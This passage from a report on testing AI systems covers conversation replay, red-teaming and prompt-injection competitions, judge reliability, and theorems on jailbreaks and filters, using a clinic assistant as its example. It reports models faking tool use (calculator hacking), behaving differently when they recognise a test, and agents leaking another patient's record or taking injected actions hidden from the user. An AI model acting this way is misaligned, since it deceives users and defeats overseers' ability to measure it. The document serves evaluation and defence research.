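2. Keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Have a judge model check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
5. After the release, apply the same checks to real conversations and compare the rates.

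The method stops after one reply because the user's recorded next message may no longer fit. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds of prohibited content that allowed a comparison, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

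A simpler forecast is that every rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was more accurate than this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Many rates had hardly changed, which made the simpler forecast hard to beat. Among the kinds whose rate changed by at least half, where a forecast is most needed, replay was more accurate on 8 of 11.

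The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, the researchers replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, which removed any difference in what users wrote. Most of the largest errors remained, so those came from differences between the replay software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

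An automated search of replayed conversations would also have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the researchers ran the search after the release.

Outside testers rarely have access to a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. Old public conversations are therefore a usable substitute, but a poor one for testing a clinic's appointment line.

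The clinic could replay its own messages. At 20 emergencies a day, a month of messages would include 600 emergencies, which a nurse would have to pick out. If a new model handled all of them correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.5%. Replay makes the test messages realistic but doesn't make rare failures easier to find. Williams and colleagues note that a replay of 1 million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million.

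### Replaying actions

An assistant that calls tools is harder to replay, because the test has to supply the tools' results. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) tested a customer-support agent on logged conversations and answered its tool calls with the data recorded at the time. This works as long as the new agent looks up the same things as the old one. If the clinic's new model checks Wednesday's appointments and the old one checked only Tuesday's, there is no recorded data for Wednesday to return.

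Letting an unreleased model use the live system would risk the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the files from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. They tested it on about 120,000 recorded sessions of internal coding work by OpenAI staff.

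A second model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick out the real one. It chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time with all four aids, which is close to chance. The researchers had tuned the simulation against this judge over eight rounds, and the simulator and judge were both versions of GPT-5.4, so a different judge might still detect the difference.

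### Whether the model recognises the test

A test is misleading if the model behaves better because the conversation looks like a test. Williams and colleagues measured signs that GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They had a separate copy of the model classify finished conversations as tests or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about evaluation and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the answer.

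| Sign of recognition in GPT-5.2 | Tests of alignment | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 99–100% | 5.4% |
| The reasoning mentions an evaluation of the model's behaviour | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning includes metagaming | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The first two rows show that the model could identify almost any test when prompted to look, but its reasoning mentioned an evaluation much less often. The separate copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A clinic's simulation could contain similar signs, such as a patient named Test or a calendar with no other bookings.

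Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. A monitor read the model's reasoning and flagged decisions as influenced by thoughts about evaluation more often in the alignment tests than in replayed conversations. This is evidence that recognition affects behaviour, but it doesn't show how much the measured failure rate would change. The clinic could estimate that by sending the model the same emergency in two forms, one obviously artificial and one copied from a real call, and comparing the failure rates.

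Replaying real conversations has been the best remedy in these experiments. All three signs appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. However, the monitors depend on the model writing down what influences it, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. GPT-5.2 is also several releases old, so its figures may not hold for current models.

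### Trials with real people

A randomised trial can establish whether people are better off with a system, which no simulation can do because its users are artificial or, in a replay, unable to respond. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Leading models had outperformed experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting experiments, but those tests did not measure manual skill, or whether a beginner could get useful advice from a model and apply it.

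The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from language models. They preregistered the design and fixed the statistical analysis before learning who had been in which group, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Independent assessors judged the results. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to how many novices completed a core set of tasks. A trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, and the models are now old, but anyone relying on the written tests alone would have expected a much larger effect.

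A trial at the clinic would randomly assign callers to the assistant or a receptionist and record who reached emergency care in time. Suppose receptionists miss 2% of emergencies and the assistant misses 4%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 1,140 emergencies in each group. If the clinic received 20 emergency calls a day in total, the trial would last nearly four months, and the assistant would miss about 46 emergencies in that time.

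The clinic could hardly accept that unless a nurse listened to every call, ready to take over. The nurse would protect the patients, but the trial would then no longer measure what callers do after they hang up, only the advice the assistant gives.

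## Red teaming as evidence

A month of replayed messages would show the clinic how its assistant handles ordinary callers, but probably none of those callers was trying to obtain another patient's record. Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a key advantage over benchmarks is that a red team can adapt its tests to the system. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, treats the two as complements, with benchmarks comparing an application to known reference points and red teaming looking for blind spots.

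A red team concentrates on messages that seem likely to cause failures, so its attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, does not measure how often the system fails in service. Suppose the clinic's team sends 500 messages and the assistant misses an emergency in 25 of them, an attack success rate of 5%. If the team found one weakness early and kept returning to it, the failure rate among real callers could be far below 5%. It could also be higher, if real callers are vague in ways the team didn't think of. The 25 messages prove that the assistant can fail, and they give the developers specific failures to repair.

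### From scope to retest

The clinic first sets the scope, which here is R1 (patient records) and R2 (emergencies) in the whole system, not just the model. For R1 it also has to assume an adversary, such as a patient's estranged husband who knows her date of birth and can phone as often as he likes but can't access the clinic's computers. For R2, which needs no adversary, the team looks for ways a frightened person might describe an emergency without the assistant recognising it.

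Showing the team the system prompt saves days of guessing at things the husband might eventually work out, even though he can't read it. The team should suit the requirements, perhaps with a security tester and a former receptionist for R1, and a paramedic and speakers of the callers' languages for R2. Language can matter a great deal. Singapore AISI reports that a 2026 challenge brought together people from 14 countries to test applications for data leaks. In one comparison published by IMDA (2026), the first success took 1.09 hours in English, while a simple question in Khmer worked immediately.

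Before the search starts, the clinic sets how many hours and messages the team will use and what counts as a success. For R1, a success could be any reply that contains an item from another patient's record, which a program can check against the database. When the team reports a success, someone else repeats the message in fresh sessions and records how often it works. Confirmation matters because most apparent failures can be false alarms, as they were in the LEST study of system cards.

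A repair should remove the cause of the failure. If a caller obtained a record because the look-up tool accepted a patient number from the conversation, the developer should change the tool, since blocking that caller's wording would leave the fault in place. The developer then repeats the original message, tries variations on it and reruns the ordinary tests in case the repair broke something else. The automated system in *CART* (2026) keeps past failures and retests them as models and applications change. In April 2025, ISO/IEC registered project 42119-7 to provide guidance on the whole process.

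### People, programs and mixed teams

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to break 30 practice systems on a public platform. Users who worked by hand eventually solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried, compared with 76.9% for those who used only programs and 63.1% for those who combined the two.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of automation. Users chose their own methods, and people who can write an attack program may already be more skilled. Some of the mixed group may have turned to programs only after failing by hand, which would lower that group's score. The researchers also classified any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the category partly measures persistence. On some creative reasoning challenges, successful manual users were about five times as fast as successful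 automated users.

The hardest challenge, brig1, shows the risk of relying on programs alone. Users made 55,201 attempts at it, and about 0.03% succeeded. None of the language model agents in *AIRTBench* (2025) solved it, although on other challenges they needed minutes where people had needed hours. A team made up only of those agents would have reported no weakness in a system that people had already broken. The agents date from mid-2025, and current ones would presumably do better.

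Success per attempt is a poor way to compare human attackers with automated ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human average, and that a program can make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person can.

Automated searchers also differ in how many failures they find. *X-AgentRed* (2026) compared three on the same four agents. The paper's own searcher found 192 harmful scenarios, and the other two found 105 and 27. *CART* found more failures than replaying fixed prompts on every system where its developers could make the comparison. Testing that adapts to a defence has overturned published robustness figures, including some reported attack success rates of 0%.

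### When success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing models by their attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. A clinic choosing between two suppliers would need both conditions to hold before preferring the model with the lower published rate.

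Their main example of the first condition is a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The first method had 392 answers to choose from for each harmful request, and the second had one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

The extra tries alone could therefore explain a gap this large. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a small Llama 2 model plain harmful requests, with no attack, 50 times each at a high temperature. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. An earlier study, using a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on that model.

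The same effect appears in the data from Mulla and colleagues. Only 1.97% of single queries succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they attempted. The success rate per challenge is more relevant to R1, because the estranged husband needs to succeed only once.

The second condition can fail because of the test prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break the supplier's policy for only one of them. The condition can also fail because of the judge. Suppose two systems both give harmful answers to half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system it flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second it flags 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The second system looks worse only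 because the judge misses fewer of its harmful answers and wrongly flags more of its harmless ones.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found a reversal of this kind in practice in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. They applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models under one attack. The table shows the results from two of the judges and the labels from a human annotator.

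| Who judged the answers | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews, while OpenAI Moderation made it look more dangerous, mostly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they aren't a perfect standard either. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm, so readers often can't tell what was counted as a success in a published success rate.

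The clinic would learn more by running its own comparison. It could give the same team equal time and the same number of tries on each supplier's model, and have a nurse check some of the judge's verdicts for both.

### Public competitions and joint tests

The company Gray Swan has run two large competitions in which members of the public tried to make AI agents break their rules. The UK AI Security Institute and several model developers sponsored both.

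| Competition | Participants | Models | Scenarios | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | almost 2,000 | 22 | 44 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 |
| Late 2025 | 464 | 13 | 41 | 271,588 | 8,648 |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking anonymous agents with simulated tools. An automated judge gave quick verdicts, and experts from the institute could review appeals. Participants made every model commit every targeted type of violation. In one session, a medical assistant looked up and disclosed another patient's record, which R1 forbids. That agent had no equivalent of the clinic's query filter, so the record was protected only if the model followed its instructions.

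*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second competition, which tested prompt injection through emails, files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

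About 3% of attempts succeeded in each competition, but the tasks and the rules for success differed, so the similarity doesn't show that agents were equally secure in both. The success rate also depends on the unit used, and the first competition's average was 12.7% when its organisers calculated it per user session rather than per attempt.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as a measure of security in real use. Participants could read the conversation before writing an attack, which real attackers rarely can, but they couldn't respond to the agent's reply. A few skilled people also had a large influence. One participant wrote a group of 63 attacks that worked, with only small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the organisers might have missed a weakness that most of the models shared.

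The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants gave no sign of running out of attacks. However, the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so many later successes may have been rewordings of earlier ones. Some successes also failed to repeat. When the researchers reran a selection of attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally succeeded against, the lowest success rates were about 50%.

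*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, argues that competitions are especially useful for models that already resist known attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the second competition, most recently in August 2026. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week public contest with prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

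National institutes have run joint tests with fixed tasks, so these tests are closer to benchmarks than to a free search. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by nine bodies, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. In the part on data leaks and fraud, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with average pass rates of about 46% and 23%.

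An agent failed a task if it did harm or refused a harmless request, and sometimes if it couldn't work its tools, so those rates don't show that the agents did harm in more than half of the tasks. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in technical failures with the tools. The two judge models disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The organisers mainly wanted to learn how to test agents. With one run per task, the figures support few firm comparisons.

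A smaller test by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes used 12 routine office and customer service tasks. Singapore AISI reports that agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle data.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the clinic's team spends 40 hours trying to break R1 and finds nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a lack of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low. For the clinic to conclude that R1 is reasonably secure, six premises have to hold:

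1. The team searched the system that patients use, with at least the knowledge and access of the assumed adversary.
2. If there had been a serious weakness, the team would probably have found it.
3. If the system were acceptably safe, the team would probably have found nothing.
4. The rule for counting successes would have recognised a disclosure.
5. The team searched long enough that more hours would have added little.
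6. Nobody has changed the system since.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate the effect of the second and third premises. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a search finds a failure in a dangerous system, and *q*₀ the probability that it finds one in an acceptably safe system. After *n* independent searches that find nothing, the odds that the system is dangerous are multiplied by

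((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))ⁿ.

The table assumes the clinic initially thinks the system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The first two pairs of probabilities are Kaur's illustrations, and the third is invented.

| Search | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Chance of danger after one search with no findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable team, strict rule for success | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Capable team, rule that counts trivial faults | 90% | 85% | 40% |
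| Weak team | 20% | 2% | 45% |

A search by the weak team that finds nothing barely changes the clinic's opinion, because that team would usually miss a real weakness. The team with the loose rule finds something in almost any system, so a search without findings is almost as unlikely for a safe system as for a dangerous one. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that a method is a good test.

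Kaur calculates that one search by the capable team provides as much evidence as a benchmark would from about 4,400 prompts without a failure, when the benchmark is testing whether a failure rate is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 1,000. But the whole search counts as one trial, however many messages it takes, because each message depends on the replies before it. A second trial requires a fresh start by another team that hasn't seen the first team's work.

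The clinic can't assume that *q*₁ is 90%. Kaur recommends measuring it with a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. The clinic could remove the patient filter from a copy of its system and ask a team that doesn't know this to attack the copy. If five independent teams all find the fault, the lower limit on *q*₁ at 95% confidence is only 55%. The planted fault must also be as hard to find as a real one, and a missing filter is probably easier to find.

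For the fifth premise, the clinic needs a record of how quickly the search stopped producing new findings. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures the number of distinct, confirmed failures per unit of time. Suppose the team's search on R2 gave the following results, with each type of missed emergency counted once.

| Hours of search (invented) | New confirmed findings | Findings per hour |
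|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 11–20 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 21–30 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 31–40 | 1 | 0.1 |

The rate of new findings halves every ten hours. If that continued, all further searching would produce about one more finding (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1), so the team might reasonably stop.

The decline may come from the team rather than the system, however. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an automated attacker's prompts lost 37–39% of their variety by the twelfth round, even though its success rate was higher than at the start. Such an attacker can stop finding new weaknesses because it keeps trying similar prompts.

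A second team can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose it finds 10 weaknesses, including 6 of the 15 (40%) that the first team found. If it also found 40% of the weaknesses the first team missed, its 10 findings are 40% of the total, which is therefore about 25. The two teams have found 19 between them, so about 6 remain, rather than the 1 estimated from the first team's record. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

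The team found nothing for R1, so there is no decline to examine. Even if every hour counted as an independent trial, 40 hours without a finding would be compatible with a rate of 3/40 per hour, or about one finding every 13 hours. At that rate, an equally skilled attacker with 100 hours would almost certainly succeed.

### One name for many practices

Red teaming can mean a month-long public competition, a program that rewrites prompts overnight or an afternoon's work by two colleagues. Chouldechova and colleagues use the term for adversarial testing, jailbreaking and related approaches. Critics object that a term this broad means very little. Someone who hears only that a company "red-teamed" its assistant doesn't know who searched, for how long or for what.

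One reply is that a finding holds however red teaming is defined. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof" by producing examples of unwanted behaviour without trying to measure how common it is. If anyone obtains another patient's record from the clinic's assistant, the assistant has failed R1, whether or not the clinic calls the exercise red teaming.

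This reply works only when the team finds something. A report of no findings is hard to interpret without details of the testing, and Kaur proposes a template for reporting them. Its fields include the assumed threat, what counts as one trial, the number of independent trials and the detection rate on a positive control. Few developers publish even the basic counts. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

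## Arguments about what can be guaranteed at all

Better tests and easier proofs would narrow the gaps in the clinic's evidence. Some researchers argue that certain gaps can never be closed, either because of mathematical limits on what programs can check or because nobody can state precisely what an AI system must avoid. Others want to build systems with mathematical guarantees from the start.

### Undecidability

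Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that the clinic cannot have a checker that always determines correctly whether a program will ever disclose a patient's record. For any program *M*, someone could write a new program that runs *M* and then, if *M* stops, discloses a record. The new program discloses a record exactly when *M* stops, so the checker would solve Turing's problem. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Such properties are undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case.

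An argument against perfect filters applies this result to text:

1. A language model can write any program.
2. Whether a program is harmful depends on what it does when it runs.
3. No checker can determine this correctly for every program.
4. Therefore, no filter can block every harmful output and pass every harmless one.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but bans on false statements of arithmetic or on programs that ever carry out a harmful action are not. For an undecidable policy, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

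*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that no verifier can certify the safe behaviour of a fully general AI over all its inputs. Rice's theorem alone doesn't support this for a particular system. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to prove a property of one program. For example, Anthropic's project with Theorem proved that particular programs end normally on any input up to a set size, although Turing showed that whether a program ends is undecidable in general.

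In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They propose that developers instead build systems from operations already proved to be safe, and require every system to stop after a finite number of steps. A limit on reply length already makes a language model stop, but nobody knows how to build a capable one from operations proved to be safe.

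Amer and colleagues' theorem assumes that a model can produce every finite text, which the length limit also rules out. If the clinic's assistant writes at most 200 words, it has finitely many possible replies, and a table listing the correct verdict on each would be a perfect filter. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, though, the table would need about 10⁸⁰⁰ entries.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asked what evidence can settle for a gatekeeper who has to approve programs based on their code. Evidence here means a finite record that a machine can check.

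| Requirement on a program | Can evidence expose every violation? | Can evidence clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never carry out a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these within a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

The first row is uneven because one forbidden action proves a violation, but a thousand harmless steps don't rule out a later one. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and misbehaves only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper that could approve every safe program would have to settle that conjecture and many others.

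A time limit makes all three requirements decidable, but deciding them can take a long time. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that is never wrong must therefore take about as long on that program as the time limit, so it is not meaningfully faster than running the program in isolation. This is a worst case, and in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that deliberately awkward programs caused the difficulty rather than typical ones.

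Undecidability also does not imply a minimum average error rate for a filter. Amer and colleagues show that for any distribution of outputs, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted. A finite set of texts accounts for nearly all of the probability, so the filter can pass the permitted texts in that set and block everything else. The proof shows that such a filter exists but gives no general way to build one.

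These results matter less to the clinic than they first appear to. R1 concerns specific actions, and Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions if it observes every action and can stop it, so the clinic's query filter works for any prompt. R2 requires the assistant to answer, so blocking a reply can violate it. If the clinic requires the emergency instruction in the first sentence, a finite record is enough to check whether the assistant gave it. The remaining difficulty is deciding which messages describe an emergency, which is a problem of medicine and language rather than a consequence of Turing's theorem.

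### Whether some prompt can always bring out bad behaviour

A second argument concerns behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a prompt can make such behaviour likely again. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume the following:

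1. The model's text is a mixture of two sources, a badly behaved one with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α, where α is greater than zero.
2. The bad source has an average score of γ or lower after every prompt, where γ is negative.
3. The sources stay distinguishable. However long the text so far, the next sentence from the bad source favours that source by at least β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities for the sentence.
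4. The attacker can use a prompt as long as the theorem requires.

It follows that for any small margin ε, some prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε.

The mechanism is the ordinary updating of odds. A sentence typical of the bad source makes it more likely that the text comes from that source, so the model continues in the same manner. If each sentence favours the bad source by exactly β, the odds on that source after *n* sentences are

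α*e*^(β*n*) / (1 − α).

Suppose α is one in a million and β is 5. The bad source's share of the next sentence is then 0.015% after one sentence of prompt, 2.2% after two, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. If the bad source were another million times rarer, the attacker would need fewer than three extra sentences of prompt to reach the same share.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common defences. Choosing the best of *n* answers adds only ln(*n*)/β sentences to the guaranteed attack, which is 1.4 for the best of 1,000 when β is 5. A protective system prompt lengthens the attack roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's good replies shift the odds back towards good behaviour, so the attacker needs more text in total. The last two results require further assumptions about how similar the sources are.

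The theorem requires more than a probability above zero, so the summary readers sometimes give, "anything possible can be prompted", is wrong. If a model writes a bad sentence once in a million times purely by chance, whatever came before, no prompt can raise that rate. The theorem doesn't apply to such a model because it has no persistent bad source for the prompt to strengthen. The first assumption is easy to satisfy by itself, since anyone can divide a model's text into a better and a worse part. The second and third are claims about real models that need testing.

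Wolf and colleagues could test them only indirectly, because nobody can extract the two sources from a model. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the bad source. About three sentences of text from this copy were enough to make the ordinary chat model behave badly, which is close to the theory's prediction. Adding the default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The experiments covered two traits, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, in models that are now old. The competitions in which people broke every model they attacked are consistent with the theorem, but they may have succeeded for other reasons.

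Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might protect a model in theory, but their own figures make this unpromising. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, α would have to be below about 10⁻⁴² before the attack guaranteed to work exceeded 20 sentences, and shorter attacks might also work. The clinic would also have to limit the length of the whole conversation, not just each message.

The theorem covers only the model and not the software around it, so R1 can still hold. For R2, most callers want help and have no reason to attack the assistant, and the clinic cannot use the theorem to estimate how often they would trigger a failure by accident.

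### Limits on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, a fast filter in front of the model cannot solve the prompting problem. For any program that writes sufficiently varied harmless prompts, there is a language model and a second program whose prompts make that model produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two programs' prompts apart.

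The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Ball and colleagues prove related results under other assumptions. "Efficient" in the table means that the filter's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

| What the filter inspects | Filters that fail | Cryptographic assumption |
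|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts, where the attacker and model share a secret key | All efficient filters | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Prompts, where the model has a public key | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption exists |
| Outputs | All efficient filters, even ones slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

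The output result also involves a specially constructed standard of harm. Cryptographers widely accept these assumptions, so the better objection is that the theorems prove only that "there is a language model" with this weakness, not that the clinic's model has it. Ball and colleagues describe the behaviour of the models they construct as contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks, including the theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop every attack, but it is little help in estimating how many attacks a given filter will miss.

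### No formal statement of harm

Even an unlimited checker would need to know what to check. The argument about specifications has three premises:

1. A proof covers only the formal statement that someone proved.
2. What people want from an AI system is that it should do no harm.
3. Nobody has a formal statement of "harm" that matches what people mean by it.

No proof can yet show that a system is harmless in the ordinary sense. *Formal methods + AI*, from the software company Galois, describes writing specifications as perhaps the hardest part of verifying learned models. It gives the example of engineers who would like to prove that a network never mistakes a stop sign for a tree, but would first have to define which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign. People use machine learning for this task because they lack such a definition.

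The clinic has the same problem with R2. It could define harm as a worse outcome than the patient would have had with a different reply. To apply this definition to the grey, sweating father, someone would have to know what his son would have done if the assistant had told him to call an ambulance, and whether the ambulance would have arrived in time. The definition would also need a rule for false alarms, since sending an ambulance unnecessarily may delay one for somebody else.

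The best objection is to the second premise. Engineers usually prove narrow properties that rule out particular harms, as the clinic can with R1, and rarely prove that anything is harmless in general. A specification can also cover a harm without defining its exact boundary, by forbidding more than necessary. Amer and colleagues answer that such caution can also do harm, because a blocked answer may have contained a warning or a remedy. A clinic assistant that refused to discuss symptoms would never give bad medical advice, but it would leave the son without the instruction he needed.

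### The programme for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to tackle the specification problem directly. In their definition, a guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- **A world model:** a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
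- **A safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier:** a method that shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, with a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, overestimating the possibilities where necessary.

Suppose the clinic wants at least 90% of callers who describe an emergency to seek emergency care. In the verifier's world model, 95% of people follow the assistant's instruction to do so, and the verifier proves that the assistant gives this instruction in at least 98% of emergencies. Counting only callers who receive the instruction, at least 0.98 × 0.95 = 93% seek care, so the system passes. If only 80% of real callers follow the instruction, the same calculation gives 78%, because the world model is wrong even though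 the proof is still correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in dangerous systems. They note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also stop applying when the surroundings change. For instance, other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. As a historical comparison, they cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is less encouraging for language models, because engineers have a good theory of how bridges carry loads but no similar theory of how people respond to text.

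They accept that "harm" and "cause" are hard to formalise, but point to existing proposals for defining both and to definitions that suit a single setting. A developer could also use several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, to reflect uncertainty about which is right. This reduces dependence on a single definition, but doesn't help if all of them omit the same kind of harm.

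#### Progress to 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. ARIA explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, the current director, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement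 on gatekeepers less likely than before.

The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where specifications are clearer and earlier projects have succeeded. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections such as those between parts of a power grid. Ammann lists healthcare triage as a possible later application, but the programme is due to end in late 2027. Its immediate goals have therefore moved from guarantees about an AI's behaviour in the world to guarantees about software and other things that AI produces. This is more achievable, and Anthropic's proofs suggest that the tools could spread quickly, but it does not affect R2.

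#### Criticisms and replies

In a related proposal, Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests using a trustworthy AI without goals of its own as a guardrail for a more powerful one. Ball and colleagues object that a weaker guardrail will miss some dangerous requests. If the guardrail is as capable as the system it guards, they question why anyone would use the untrusted system.

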